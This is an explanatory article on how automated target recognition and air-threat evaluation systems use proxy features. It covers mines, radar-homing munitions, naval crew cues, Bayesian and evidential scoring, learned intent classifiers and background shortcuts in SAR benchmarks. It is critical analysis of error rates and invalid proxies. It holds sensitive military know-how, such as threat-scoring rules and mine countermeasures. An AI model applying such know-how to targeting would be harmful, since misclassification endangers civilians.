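# Proxy features in automated target recognition and threat classification

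## What does a target classifier measure, and what is it asked to decide?

A target classifier is any rule set or trained model that assigns a sensed object, site or person to a class relevant to attack, such as "tank", "hostile missile" or "militant". Target classifiers range from the spring in a landmine to a model that rates a phone's owner from call records. One type, automatic target recognition (ATR), is software that detects and classifies objects in sensor data such as radar or video. ATR has existed since the 1970s, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), which summarises a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Simpler mechanisms are older; the British were using a magnetic sea mine by July 1918.

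All of these devices assign a category to a physical reading or a data record, and the category often implies more than the reading supports. For example, a radar return gives range and speed, but the label "hostile" describes allegiance and purpose, which a radar return does not contain.

### Four questions

An operator looking at a blip on a screen has to decide whether something is there, what type of object it is, whose it is, and what the people controlling it intend.

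Sensors give fairly direct evidence of whether an object is present and what type it is. A solid object reflects a radar pulse or gives off heat, though flocks of birds return echoes too. The evidence of type is less direct, but it still comes from the object itself. The vibration or spin of engines, wheels and rotors adds its own pattern to the radar echo, and researchers have used that pattern to tell wheeled vehicles from tracked ones.

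Ownership is harder to detect. Two armies may drive the same model of tank, in which case troops rely on agreed markings. Russian federal forces wore white armbands in the First Chechen War because the two sides' equipment looked so similar. Aircraft use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer by transponder. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and a light civilian aircraft may carry none.

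Intent is even harder to assess. In *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, Roux and van Vuuren (2007) reviewed the software that ranks approaching aircraft for ground-based air defence. They divide threat evaluation, which means scoring how dangerous a detected object is, into capability and intent. They call capability fairly straightforward to assess, but write that judgements of intent are often very subjective and rest on cues such as speed, heading, altitude, emissions from a fire-control radar and attempts to avoid tracking. They cite several reasons for the difficulty. The relevant evidence may be scattered across a wide area and a long period, it may take almost any form, and nobody has a good model of how a particular mind produces behaviour.

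Military engineers make similar distinctions when they design data fusion systems, which combine data from several sources. A model that a US defence research group developed in 1987, and that others have since revised, divides the work into successive levels: signals, single entities and their identity, relationships among entities, and the likely impact of what each entity may do. Roux and van Vuuren place threat evaluation mainly at the impact level. In their scheme, it receives only tracks (a sensor system's records of single moving objects over time) that earlier stages have classed as hostile or unknown, and it may treat all of them as threats. A mistake about ownership therefore carries over into threat evaluation, which does not recheck the label.

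### Target profiles

A proxy feature is a measurable sign used in place of a fact that nobody can measure directly, such as a fast descent in place of an intention to attack. A target profile is the set of sensor readings or data values that a system treats as representing a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the term in much the same way. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists the shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle as examples. In a short paper, Article 36 (2019), a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, writes of "proxy indicators" of an intended target, and its examples also include weight and acoustic signature.

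Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) gives the fullest account. It describes three steps: a sensor produces data, a machine compares the data with a target profile, and the weapon applies force where the two match. In its clearest example, landmines, an anti-personnel mine goes off under a weight of more than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kg. The mines are designed for soldiers and vehicles, but they respond to weight, so a farmer or a cow can also set one off.

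A magnetic sea mine has a target profile with only one condition, a magnetic change larger than a set amount. A steel ship disturbs the magnetic field around it, and early magnetic mines used a magnetised needle as a switch that responded to the vertical part of the ship's field, as the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2017) explains. A large enough change is decent evidence that a ship is present, but it carries no information about ownership, so a neutral freighter can set off the mine as well as an enemy destroyer can. The people who lay the mine choose the waters on the assumption that only enemy ships will sail there. They also need a suitable threshold, because a low one makes the mine react to small craft and stray disturbances, while a high one lets a warship with a weak field pass. Holmes's *Exploitation of a ship's magnetic field signatures* sets out a strategy for choosing the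 best threshold.

Weapons that home on radar use a sign more closely tied to the target's function. The American HARM missile has a receiver in its nose and steers towards radar emissions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-88 HARM* (2022). Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars, and IAI's website adds that forces can launch it without knowing where the target is. These are the manufacturer's claims, but the principle is sound enough, because an air-defence radar has to transmit to do its job. Whether the radar is an enemy's still has to be determined separately, either from a list of the signals that the other side's radars use or, as with the mine,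 from the choice of area.

A target profile never exactly matches the set of things its users want to hit. Article 36 calls the profile an approximation of intent and argues that the mismatch matters more the longer a system stays active and the more objects it encounters.

### Written proxies and learned proxies

A designer can write a proxy into a system as a rule, such as "heavier than 150 kg" or "descending faster than a given rate". A model can also learn a proxy from labelled examples. Developers show the model many cases with the right answer (tank, truck, empty field), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. The model can use any regularity that helps separate the labels, including ones that nobody chose. Sometimes it relies on an easy cue, such as the ground behind a vehicle, that predicts the label in its data but not in the real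 world. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

A learned rule is much harder for an outsider to read and object to than a written one. Article 36 points out that people may be unable to tell which features of an object trigger recognition, and that objects which trigger it wrongly may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice. A commander then has little idea what else fits the profile. The problem is worse if the model keeps learning after launch, because the profile may no longer be the one the commander approved. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful.

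The contrast is limited, because the 10 kg rule was easy to read but still not a good test for soldiers, and people also shape learned proxies through the sensors, the examples and above all the labels. The label "militant" on a photograph records somebody's judgement about the person in it, and that judgement may well have rested on proxies too. A model trained on such photographs can become very good at reproducing the judgement, but training it on more data of the same kind will not make it measure allegiance.

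### How a proxy fails

A proxy can fail in five ways, and it helps to keep them apart because a repair for one often leaves the others untouched.

Some proxies are invalid from the start. Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers writing in August 2025, imagine a system whose programmers treated prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, in a population where migrant workers use them heavily. Better sensors would not help, because the system would mistake migrant workers for enemies even when it detected their cards correctly.

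Other proxies work in one place or period but not in another. Engine heat may be an adequate sign of enemy armour in an area without civilian traffic, but it is a very bad one on a shared road. A group of men with rifles may be a fighting unit in one district and, as Bruun and Bo note, a hunting party or a festival crowd in another. A proxy can also stop working within hours. On 4 August 1972 American military pilots south of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam saw more than two dozen sea mines explode for no apparent reason, as UCAR's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018) recounts. Magnetised gas from the Sun had reached the Earth in 15 hours instead of the usual three days or so. It set off mines designed to detect passing ships, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *1972 solar storm triggered Vietnam War mystery* (2018). The US Navy also blamed the storm,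 and later researchers found that explanation broadly consistent with the storm's other effects. If they are right, the sensors correctly detected a magnetic change, but no ship had caused it.

Measurements can also be missing or wrong. Every system has to handle missing values somehow, and if its designers count a silent transponder as a point towards "hostile", a failure caused by a blown fuse will be treated as evidence of intent. Bad readings also affect later stages of processing. Roux and van Vuuren warn that good fusion algorithms cannot make up for poor data, and that a weak algorithm at a low level can lead to unexpected proposals at higher levels, where an operator sees only the result.

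A stored label such as "command post" can be correct when an analyst enters it and become false later. Many of the buildings that armies attack are civilian objects that become military objectives only through their use, as the ICRC stresses, and their use can change. A person's status can also change within minutes, as when a soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight and so gains protection from attack. A classification can therefore be false when the weapon arrives, even if the sensor worked properly and the record matched what the analyst knew.

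Opponents study profiles to avoid or imitate them. In the Second World War, the British magnetised their ships in the opposite direction, a procedure called deperming, to weaken the field that triggered German magnetic mines. Minesweepers towed a generator that imitated a ship's field to set the mines off early. Opponents can also copy marks of identity. Ukrainian troops changed their armbands from yellow tape to blue after the 2022 invasion to keep Russians from infiltrating their ranks. Roux and van Vuuren list deception and evasion among the cues for hostile intent, so an aircraft that hides from one proxy may trigger another.

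### Counting the errors

In this invented example, a classifier examines 1,000 trucks on a road network, and 50 of them carry weapons for the enemy.

| | Weapons truck | Other truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as target | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a harmless, civilian or friendly object or person that the system classifies as a target. There are 95 in this example. A false negative is a true target that the system misses, and there are 5. The base rate is the share of true targets among everything the system examines, which is 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are true targets, which is 45 out of 140, or about 32 per cent.

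The system flags 90 per cent of the weapons trucks, leaves 90 per cent of the other trucks unflagged, and classifies 90 per cent of all 1,000 trucks correctly. Any of these figures quoted alone would flatter the system, because roughly two of every three trucks it flags are harmless. That proportion rises as weapons trucks become rarer.

The figures also depend on which of the four questions is being tested. Scoring the same 140 flags on whether each object is a truck raises precision to 100 per cent, though the system has not changed. Article 36 describes a related worry that testers might try an engine-heat profile only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it targets only armoured vehicles. Such a test contains no civilian engines, so it cannot produce the most important false positive, which is flagging one of them.

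Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A narrow profile misses real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it, and a crude one includes more things that nobody meant to attack. Article 36 argues that cruder profiles therefore call for tighter control over where the weapon operates. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A ship may sink if it fails to stop an incoming missile, but a patrol that lets a suspicious truck pass can often look again.

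When a system is meant to detect civilians, the dangerous error can be a false negative. Bruun and Bo describe software that estimates who is near a planned strike but misses people in wheelchairs because its training data included too few of them. For the person missed, this error may be as deadly as a false positive in a target classifier. Proposed weapons that hold fire when they detect an ambulance or a medical emblem carry the same risk, because they rely on a second profile to recognize what to spare, and that profile has its own proxies.

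### Weapons that engage and systems that advise

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in what happens after a classification. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. It applies force when sensor data match a generalised profile. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it covers mines, some loitering munitions, and the close-in guns that shoot at missiles approaching a ship. It excludes a missile that only locks on to a target somebody has already picked. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people who decide on the attack. According to Bruun and Bo, a misidentification by an autonomous weapon causes harm directly, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone acts on the recommendation.

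The difference affects when a human can catch a mistake. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object that will trigger a strike and probably will not know it beforehand, so the ICRC wants commanders to judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon. That is feasible only within narrow limits. Militaries mostly stay within those limits today, with the notorious exception of mines. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees the limits loosening as loitering munitions spread and the range of targets grows.

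With decision support, a person can in principle check each proposal against other evidence. How much protection this check gives depends on the time available, on whether the person sees the underlying readings or only a score, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The two kinds of system are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. Roux and van Vuuren describe threat-evaluation software that advises a human operator in ground-based air defence, while navies often run related systems fully automatically against incoming missiles.

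## How do defence systems infer intent from position and movement?

A warship's radar supplies the position, speed and heading of every aircraft it tracks. The crew has to use these readings, and whatever else it knows, to judge which aircraft might attack. Several published algorithms for making this judgement use cues taken from studies of US Navy crews, so this section begins with how crews make it.

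### What naval crews look at

In the late 1980s the crew of the USS Stark failed to recognise a real threat, and the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for one. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. One result was a prototype display that used an algorithm to rank threats. Experienced personnel found the algorithm too simple, so researchers went back to studying how people rate aircraft.

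Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise the results. The participants were Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles, working in the combat information centres of ships with the Aegis weapon system. The researchers identified 18 cues and weighted each by how often participants used it and how early they turned to it. Six cues stood out. In order of weight, they were:

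- the country the aircraft probably came from
- its IFF mode, meaning the kind of transponder signal it gives
- intelligence reports
- altitude
- nearness to an airlane, a known commercial air route
- radar emissions, which typically reveal the type of radar on board

The other cues included speed, heading, distance, recent manoeuvres and whether the aircraft carried weapons. Participants typically used only 6 to 13 cues for any one aircraft.

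Speed and heading are not among the top six cues, although radar tracking supplies them for almost any aircraft. Most of the heavily weighted cues concern what the aircraft is and where it belongs. The crews judged intent largely from identity and used movement to check whether that identity made sense. The weights measure only which cues people consulted, so the method cannot show whether a cue that officers consult early and often is good evidence of an attack.

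### How a template produces a rating

The participants did not start from nothing and add up evidence. They started with a guess about the kind of aircraft, such as an airliner or a tactical military aircraft, and the guess determined which cues they checked. Liebhaber and Feher call this starting point a template. It contains a set of relevant cues, a range of expected values for each cue and a baseline threat rating. They turned it into a model with these steps:

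1. The operator adopts a template. The researchers inferred that templates existed, but did not study how people form or choose them.
2. The operator compares the six critical cues with the expected ranges.
3. A value outside its range lowers the "fit" between aircraft and template by the weight of that cue.
4. Each value also moves the threat rating up or down from the baseline. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8, on a scale from 1 to 7.
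5. If all six cues are as expected, the assessment stops. If any is not, the operator goes on to the template's other cues until the fit returns to 100 per cent or the cues run out.

The researchers based the adjustments in step 4 on experienced personnel's judgements of how threatening particular changes were. The figure of 1.8 therefore summarises expert opinion and was not derived from how often aircraft flying at 500 knots attack ships. Airliners commonly cruise at speeds not far below that.

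Step 5 saves time for a crew with many tracks to watch, but it means that an aircraft that looks normal on the six critical cues is never checked on the rest. An attacker who can imitate an airliner's route, height and transponder signal has therefore passed most of the test.

### When the data conflict with the template

Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that participants switched templates when data conflicted with the one they were using. Instead, participants fitted the data into that template. In about 36 per cent of cases with unexpected data, they offered a way to reconcile the two, which the researchers call an accommodation.

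An accommodation could be either an explanation, which attributed the odd reading to some other cause, or a guess at what the aircraft was trying to do. If an airliner strayed from its airlane, one officer might say that the pilot was avoiding a storm, and another that the pilot was looking for the ship. Both count towards the 36 per cent, so the figure shows that officers often explained an awkward fact without giving up their first idea of what the aircraft was. It does not measure how often they excused suspicious behaviour.

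This habit can cause errors in either direction. An officer may find an innocent reason for each warning sign after first assuming that an aircraft is an airliner, or read an ordinary turn as a manoeuvre after assuming that it is an attacking fighter. The participants also responded more to particular cues than to the overall pattern. One unexpected value among the six critical cues often changed a rating, even when everything else about the aircraft was normal.

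Liebhaber and Feher tested their model by writing it as a rule-based algorithm, running it on data from an earlier experiment and comparing its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was .708, so the algorithm accounted for roughly half of the variation in the human ratings (.708² ≈ 0.5). The reported significance level (p = .022) corresponds to about ten data points, which suggests that the comparison covered only about ten tracks. The test was therefore small, although the algorithm stayed within the range of disagreement among the officers.

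Even a perfect correlation would show only that the software rates aircraft as officers do. Like the officers, the algorithm rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones, but software modelled closely on human judgement will tend to repeat human mistakes. An officer who checks a doubtful rating against the software's therefore gets little independent evidence of whether the rating is right.

### Capability, proximity and intent

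Roux and van Vuuren distinguish two parts of threat evaluation, capability and intent, and engineers usually add a third, proximity. Hammond (2017) sets out the inputs to all three in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group.

| Heading | Question | Typical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Could it do damage? | Type of aircraft or missile, weapon range, fuel |
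| Proximity | How near could it come, and how soon? | Distance, closest point of approach, time to reach it |
| Intent | Does it mean to attack? | IFF response, fire-control radar, heading, manoeuvres, flight plan, political climate |

Proximity, like capability, rests largely on sensor measurements, so Hammond considers it easier to assess than intent.

The closest point of approach is the place where an aircraft will be nearest to the ship if neither changes speed or direction. If **r** is the aircraft's position relative to the ship and **v** its relative velocity, the time to that point is −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|². For example, suppose an aircraft is flying east at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) on a line that passes 10 km north of a stationary ship. If it is 40 km west of the nearest point on that line, it will get there in 160 seconds. Hammond also computes a "time before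 hit", which assumes that the aircraft flies to the nearest point and then turns straight for the ship. The last 10 km takes another 40 seconds, for a total of 200.

The calculation of the closest point of approach is exact, but it gives the same result for a bomber as for an airliner whose route happens to pass near the ship. It also assumes a constant course, which is more realistic for the airliner than for the bomber, whose pilot can turn at any moment. Heading affects the closest point of approach and is also listed in the table as a sign of intent, so a course towards the ship can count against an aircraft twice.

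Çöçelli and Arkın (2017), of the Turkish defence company Aselsan, designed the method in *A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data* for ships that lack IFF, radar-emission sensors and a radar that measures height. The system uses only a track's position, speed and course, and whether it is in the air or on the sea. For aircraft it scores speed, distance, heading, manoeuvre, closest point of approach and time before hit, none of which is among the US Navy's six critical cues.

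For boats, the method uses change of speed instead of manoeuvre, and treats slowing down as more suspicious than speeding up. A boat that slows near a warship may be preparing an attack, or it may be a fishing boat hauling in a net. Çöçelli and Arkın acknowledge that movement gives only limited insight into intent. They tuned the weights by observing the algorithm in trials, and evaluated it on synthetic scenarios.

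### Rules, scores and networks

The simplest way to combine cues is a chain of if-then rules. In a hypothetical tree that Hammond describes, the software first checks whether the aircraft gives a correct IFF reply. If it does not, the software checks whether it is a military type and, if so, whether its fire-control radar is on. Anyone can read such a tree and dispute its rules. But every answer must be yes or no, even though sensor data are uncertain and often incomplete.

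In a weighted sum, each cue adds or subtracts points, so no single cue decides the classification. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* (Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2005) uses one to simulate an air-defence team. The simulation adds up points for closing course, speed, altitude, signal, origin and IFF mode, then compares the total with thresholds that depend on the alert level. An aircraft counts as hostile with at least 600 points at alert level White, 500 at Yellow and 450 at Red. The same 460 points would make an aircraft neutral at White, suspect at Yellow and hostile at Red. The thresholds came from expert advice and the practice of operating naval forces.

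It is reasonable to lower a threshold when attacks are more likely, since the same behaviour then deserves more suspicion. But a points system provides no way to check whether a drop of 150 points matches the real change in danger. The simulation also changes the weights of the cues with the alert level, so the level affects the outcome through both the threshold and the weights.

A Bayesian network replaces points with probabilities. Each variable is a node, links show which variables depend on which, and a table at each node gives the probability of each value for every combination of values in the nodes it depends on. Hammond gives a small example with three nodes: capability, hostile intent and threat. The chance that the aircraft is capable of an attack is 0.9. The chance of hostile intent is 0.7 if it is capable and 0.2 if it is not. An aircraft with both properties is certainly a threat,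 one with capability alone is a threat with probability 0.1, and one with intent alone with probability 0.2. The total is

0.9 × 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.661,

or about 66 per cent.

Nearly all of that result comes from the 0.7 probability that a capable aircraft has hostile intent, which somebody had to supply. If the probability were 0.07, the same calculation would give about 15 per cent. The network makes this assumption explicit and applies it consistently, but it cannot determine which figure is right.

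An evidential network lets its designer represent ignorance explicitly. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, in which a person can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Suppose an officer thinks that an active fire-control radar means a weapon launch in between 70 and 90 per cent of cases. In Hammond's notation, 0.7 of the belief goes to "launch", 0.1 to "no launch", and the remaining 0.2 stays uncommitted. A single probability of 80 per cent would not show how well supported the estimate was.

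Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, built a network of this kind for air combat. They score hostile intent from 0 to 6 with the rule

intent = evasive manoeuvre + 2 × fire-control radar + countermeasures + political climate + non-friendly identity,

where each term is 1 if true and 0 if false. Capability, from 0 to 4, combines weapon range with how imminent an attack looks, and threat is the sum of intent and capability. The numbers are illustrative, as Benavoli and colleagues say of the intent rule, but they show how much a scoring rule can hide. Identity contributes only one point. During a war, an aircraft that is certainly friendly can score 5 out of 6 for hostile intent if it manoeuvres, uses countermeasures and switches on its radar. The political climate adds a point to every aircraft in the region, so it raises all the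 scores without helping to tell one aircraft from another.

In one example, Benavoli and colleagues feed the network a series of reports. The belief that the aircraft is keeping to its flight plan reaches 0.9, and they describe keeping to a flight plan as a strong indication that an aircraft is friendly or neutral. But after further reports of a missing IFF reply, countermeasures and an active fire-control radar, the most probable threat level is 8 out of 10. The fire-control radar has the most influence. If it is off, the most probable level falls to 4 or 5.

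Uncommitted belief also causes a problem when a commander has to make a decision. The method keeps this belief separate until the commander needs a probability, then divides it equally among the possibilities. With no information, each of the eleven threat levels from 0 to 10 becomes equally likely. Benavoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is balanced. But it gives a completely unknown aircraft a 45 per cent chance of having a threat level of 6 or more, which seems alarmingly high when most aircraft in the area may be airliners.

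### Bayes' rule and cues with a shared cause

Bayes' rule shows how much a cue should change the odds that an aircraft is hostile. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the cue's likelihood ratio, which is the share of hostile aircraft that show the cue divided by the share of harmless aircraft that show it.

Suppose, in an invented case, that 1 aircraft in 1,000 near a ship is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. One aircraft has a silent transponder (likelihood ratio 10), does not answer radio calls (ratio 5) and is descending towards the ship (ratio 20). Multiplying gives

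(1 / 999) × 10 × 5 × 20 = 1,000 / 999,

or almost exactly even odds. The probability that the aircraft is hostile is about 50 per cent.

Three strong warning signs have raised the probability from 0.1 per cent to only 50 per cent. The result also depends heavily on the base rate. With the same three cues, a base rate of 1 in 100 gives 91 per cent, and 1 in 10,000 gives 9 per cent. Crews rarely have a count from which to estimate the base rate, and the alert levels in Ozkan and colleagues' simulation can be read as a rough substitute for one.

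The multiplication also assumes that the cues are independent among both hostile and harmless aircraft. Suppose that 80 per cent of hostile aircraft have silent transponders and 80 per cent do not answer the radio, while the figures for harmless aircraft are 8 and 16 per cent. These shares produce the ratios of 10 and 5 used above. If the cues were independent within each group, only about 1.3 per cent of harmless aircraft would show both (0.08 × 0.16), and the combined ratio of 50 would be correct.

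But one electrical fault can silence both devices. If every harmless aircraft with a dead transponder also has a dead radio, then 8 per cent of harmless aircraft show both signs, about six times as many as the multiplication assumed. Hostile crews, for their part, may switch both devices off together, so that 80 per cent of hostile aircraft show both. The ratio for the pair is then 0.80 / 0.08 = 10. Once the transponder is known to be silent, the radio adds nothing. The correct odds are

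(1 / 999) × 10 × 20 = 200 / 999,

which is a probability of about 17 per cent, a third of the first answer. If the fault has also led the pilot to descend towards the nearest airfield, the third cue is worth less too.

A Bayesian network can account for an electrical fault that silences both an aircraft's transponder and its radio if the designer adds a node for the fault and links it to both silences. But the designer has to anticipate the fault and have some idea of how common it is. A points system that adds one score for the transponder and another for the radio cannot represent a common cause. Evidential methods have the same problem when they use Dempster's standard rule for combining beliefs, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

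Badly chosen numbers can also produce the opposite error, making an aircraft with two warning signs look safer than an aircraft with one. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a missing IFF reply means a non-friendly aircraft in only 10 to 30 per cent of cases, and that the same range applies to an aircraft that does not match a flight plan. Either sign alone gives a probability of about 20 per cent, once the uncommitted belief is shared out, but combining the two by Dempster's rule gives about 8 per cent. The range of 10 to 30 per cent already reflects the fact that most silent aircraft are friendly, so combining two such figures counts that fact twice. A likelihood ratio avoids the mistake because it keeps the base rate separate from the evidence.

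### Models that learn intent

All the methods described so far rely on numbers that people chose. More recent work trains models on examples, which could replace opinion with data, depending on where the examples come from.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a two-stage system for the pilot of a combat aircraft. Only the stage that identifies the type of a target aircraft uses learned models. Three trained classifiers assign the target to one of eight types using short slices of its track, with data including altitude, velocity, acceleration, turn rate and radar echo strength. Short slices allow a quick first answer, which the system refines as more data arrive.

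Because a bomber and an airliner move similarly and return similar echoes, Bhutia and colleagues also let the system assign belief to the pair. If a classifier assigns 0.45 to "bomber" and 0.35 to "airliner", their formula moves 0.70 to "bomber or airliner" and leaves about 0.06 and 0.04 on the separate types. They argue that a pilot is better off being told that the aircraft is one of two types than being confidently told the wrong one.

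The intent stage uses handcrafted rules to classify aircraft as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. The rules take into account the estimated type, the distance and three angles that describe how the two aircraft are positioned and pointed. Unlike the Navy's participants, the system stops combining new evidence about intent with old evidence when the two differ too sharply, and starts afresh.

Bhutia and colleagues report 88 per cent accuracy for aircraft type and 93 per cent for intent. Intent is the harder question, but the system had to sort aircraft into only three classes of intent, compared with eight types. The researchers also generated the tracks themselves, because no public dataset existed, and assigned each aircraft its intent. The 93 per cent therefore measures agreement with their labels, and is little evidence of how often the system would be right about a real pilot.

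In *DroneShield-AI*, Bayizere (2026) trains a neural network to recognise the intent of drones. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher in Kigali, who reports the test results with unusual frankness in the second version. The network assigns 30 seconds of flight to one of six classes: civilian delivery, aerial photography, perimeter surveillance, area reconnaissance, attack and swarm coordination. The paper defines each class as a pattern of movement. "Attack", for instance, means a fast, straight approach with a rapid descent towards the target.

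The training flights came from a simulator. Bayizere checked the simulated harmless flights against 600 real aircraft tracks but had no comparable data for hostile ones, and the revised preprint calls the intent classes "authored constructions". On simulated test flights, the network was right 94.9 per cent of the time. A trivial model using eight summary statistics reached 89.9 per cent, and up to 100 per cent when it had the whole flight. The task was easy because the simulator gave the flights for each intent a recognisable shape.

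The neural network did hold up much better than the simple model when Bayizere made the data noisier. Another test exposed a shortcut, as accuracy with the original input features fell to 68.9 per cent when the layout of the simulated site changed. Features that did not depend on the site's scale kept accuracy at 89.9 per cent, so Bayizere trained the final network on those.

DroneShield-AI combines the outputs of radio, sound and camera detectors into a single threat score between 0 and 1. Each detector reports its confidence in its answer, and the software at first treated that confidence as evidence of a drone even when the answer was "no drone". When Bayizere ran the detectors on background noise, all three correctly reported no drone, but the combined score was 0.68. The system rates that score as "critical", the level that calls for emergency procedures. Bayizere found and corrected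 the error.

In both projects, people decided what hostile behaviour looks like, and nobody checked the hostile labels against the known intentions of real pilots or drone operators. Earlier studies of aircraft intent have much the same limitation. Bhutia and colleagues note that these studies used custom datasets from different simulated battles, each with its own features and definitions of intent, and that no shared public benchmark exists. Scores on different datasets therefore cannot be compared, and none of them can replace a test on real encounters.

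Field flights could in principle provide better labels. Bayizere planned to collect more than 500 labelled flights for each class by the end of 2026, with Rwanda's civil aviation authority and the UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo. These flights would test the system with real sensors, weather and drones. But when an operator flies an attack pattern on request, the label records the instruction rather than hostile intent. A real attacker may have studied the same pattern and be trying to look like a delivery flight.

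## What do image-based target recognisers rely on?

A model trained to identify the type of a vehicle in an image may recognise the ground around the vehicle instead of the vehicle itself. This can happen even though the vehicle's shape is visible, which should make the task easier than judging a pilot's intentions.

People often illustrate the problem with a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, but someone noticed that the pictures with tanks were from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so it had learned to recognise the weather instead. The details vary between tellings, and nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment. However, researchers have documented the same kind of error with radar images of vehicles since 2004.

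### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

Much of this research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A longer antenna gives a sharper picture, but no aircraft can carry one that is hundreds of metres long. A SAR system instead records echoes from many points along its flight path, and a computer combines them as if one very long antenna had received them. SAR works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and in bad weather because its signals pass through cloud. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) also lists long range and fast processing among its military advantages. The disadvantages it lists are cost, size, power consumption and the fact that a radar reveals its position when it transmits.

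Each pixel in a SAR image records how strongly one spot on the ground reflected the radar pulse. Corners and flat plates on a vehicle appear as bright points. The ground behind the vehicle, which the beam did not reach, appears as a dark shadow. The vehicle and its shadow are surrounded by clutter, the speckled return from grass, soil or whatever else is there. The bright points change as the vehicle turns and as the depression angle, the angle between the horizontal and the radar's line of sight, increases.

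The usual benchmark is MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the late 1990s. It has ten classes, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a model trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and then classifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99 per cent right.

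The test is much easier than that score suggests. The radar's downward angle is almost the same in the training and test sets, and the vehicles stand in similar flat grassland. The serial numbers listed by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf also show that both sets contain the same 14 vehicles, and eight of the ten classes have only one vehicle each. For example, all 195 test images of a BTR-60 troop carrier show the same BTR-60 that appears in the training images. A model could pass by memorising that one vehicle, so its score would be little evidence of how well it recognises other BTR-60s.

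Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf also object that the evaluation is unrealistic because developers know the test images in advance. They found more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 versions of the harder ones, so published scores are often not comparable.

### The ground around the vehicle

In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They cautioned against assuming that the results would hold in real conditions. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts their work and the studies that followed.

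Some of those studies trained new models on only part of each image to measure how much information that part contains. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it classified more than 40 per cent of images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In the same year, Heiligers and Huizing reached 97.2 per cent accuracy using only the vehicles and 77.0 per cent using only their shadows.

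Other studies trained a model on whole images, then altered the test images to see what it relied on. Belloni and colleagues (2021) found that removing the clutter cut a classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent it scored with the vehicle hidden. Some of that fall may come from the blanking itself, because blank areas are unlike anything in the training images. Geng and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by swapping one patch of clutter for another, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

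The vehicle alone therefore contains enough information for a score of about 97 per cent, yet models trained on whole images also come to depend on the ground and do badly when the familiar ground is missing.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much each region contributes. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the clutter (C), the target (T) and the shadow (S), and the winnings are the model's raw score for the correct class. If v is the score with only the listed regions visible, and noise fills the rest, the clutter's contribution is

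⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

Each bracket gives the gain from adding clutter to a different combination of regions. The weights average these gains over every order in which the three regions could be added.

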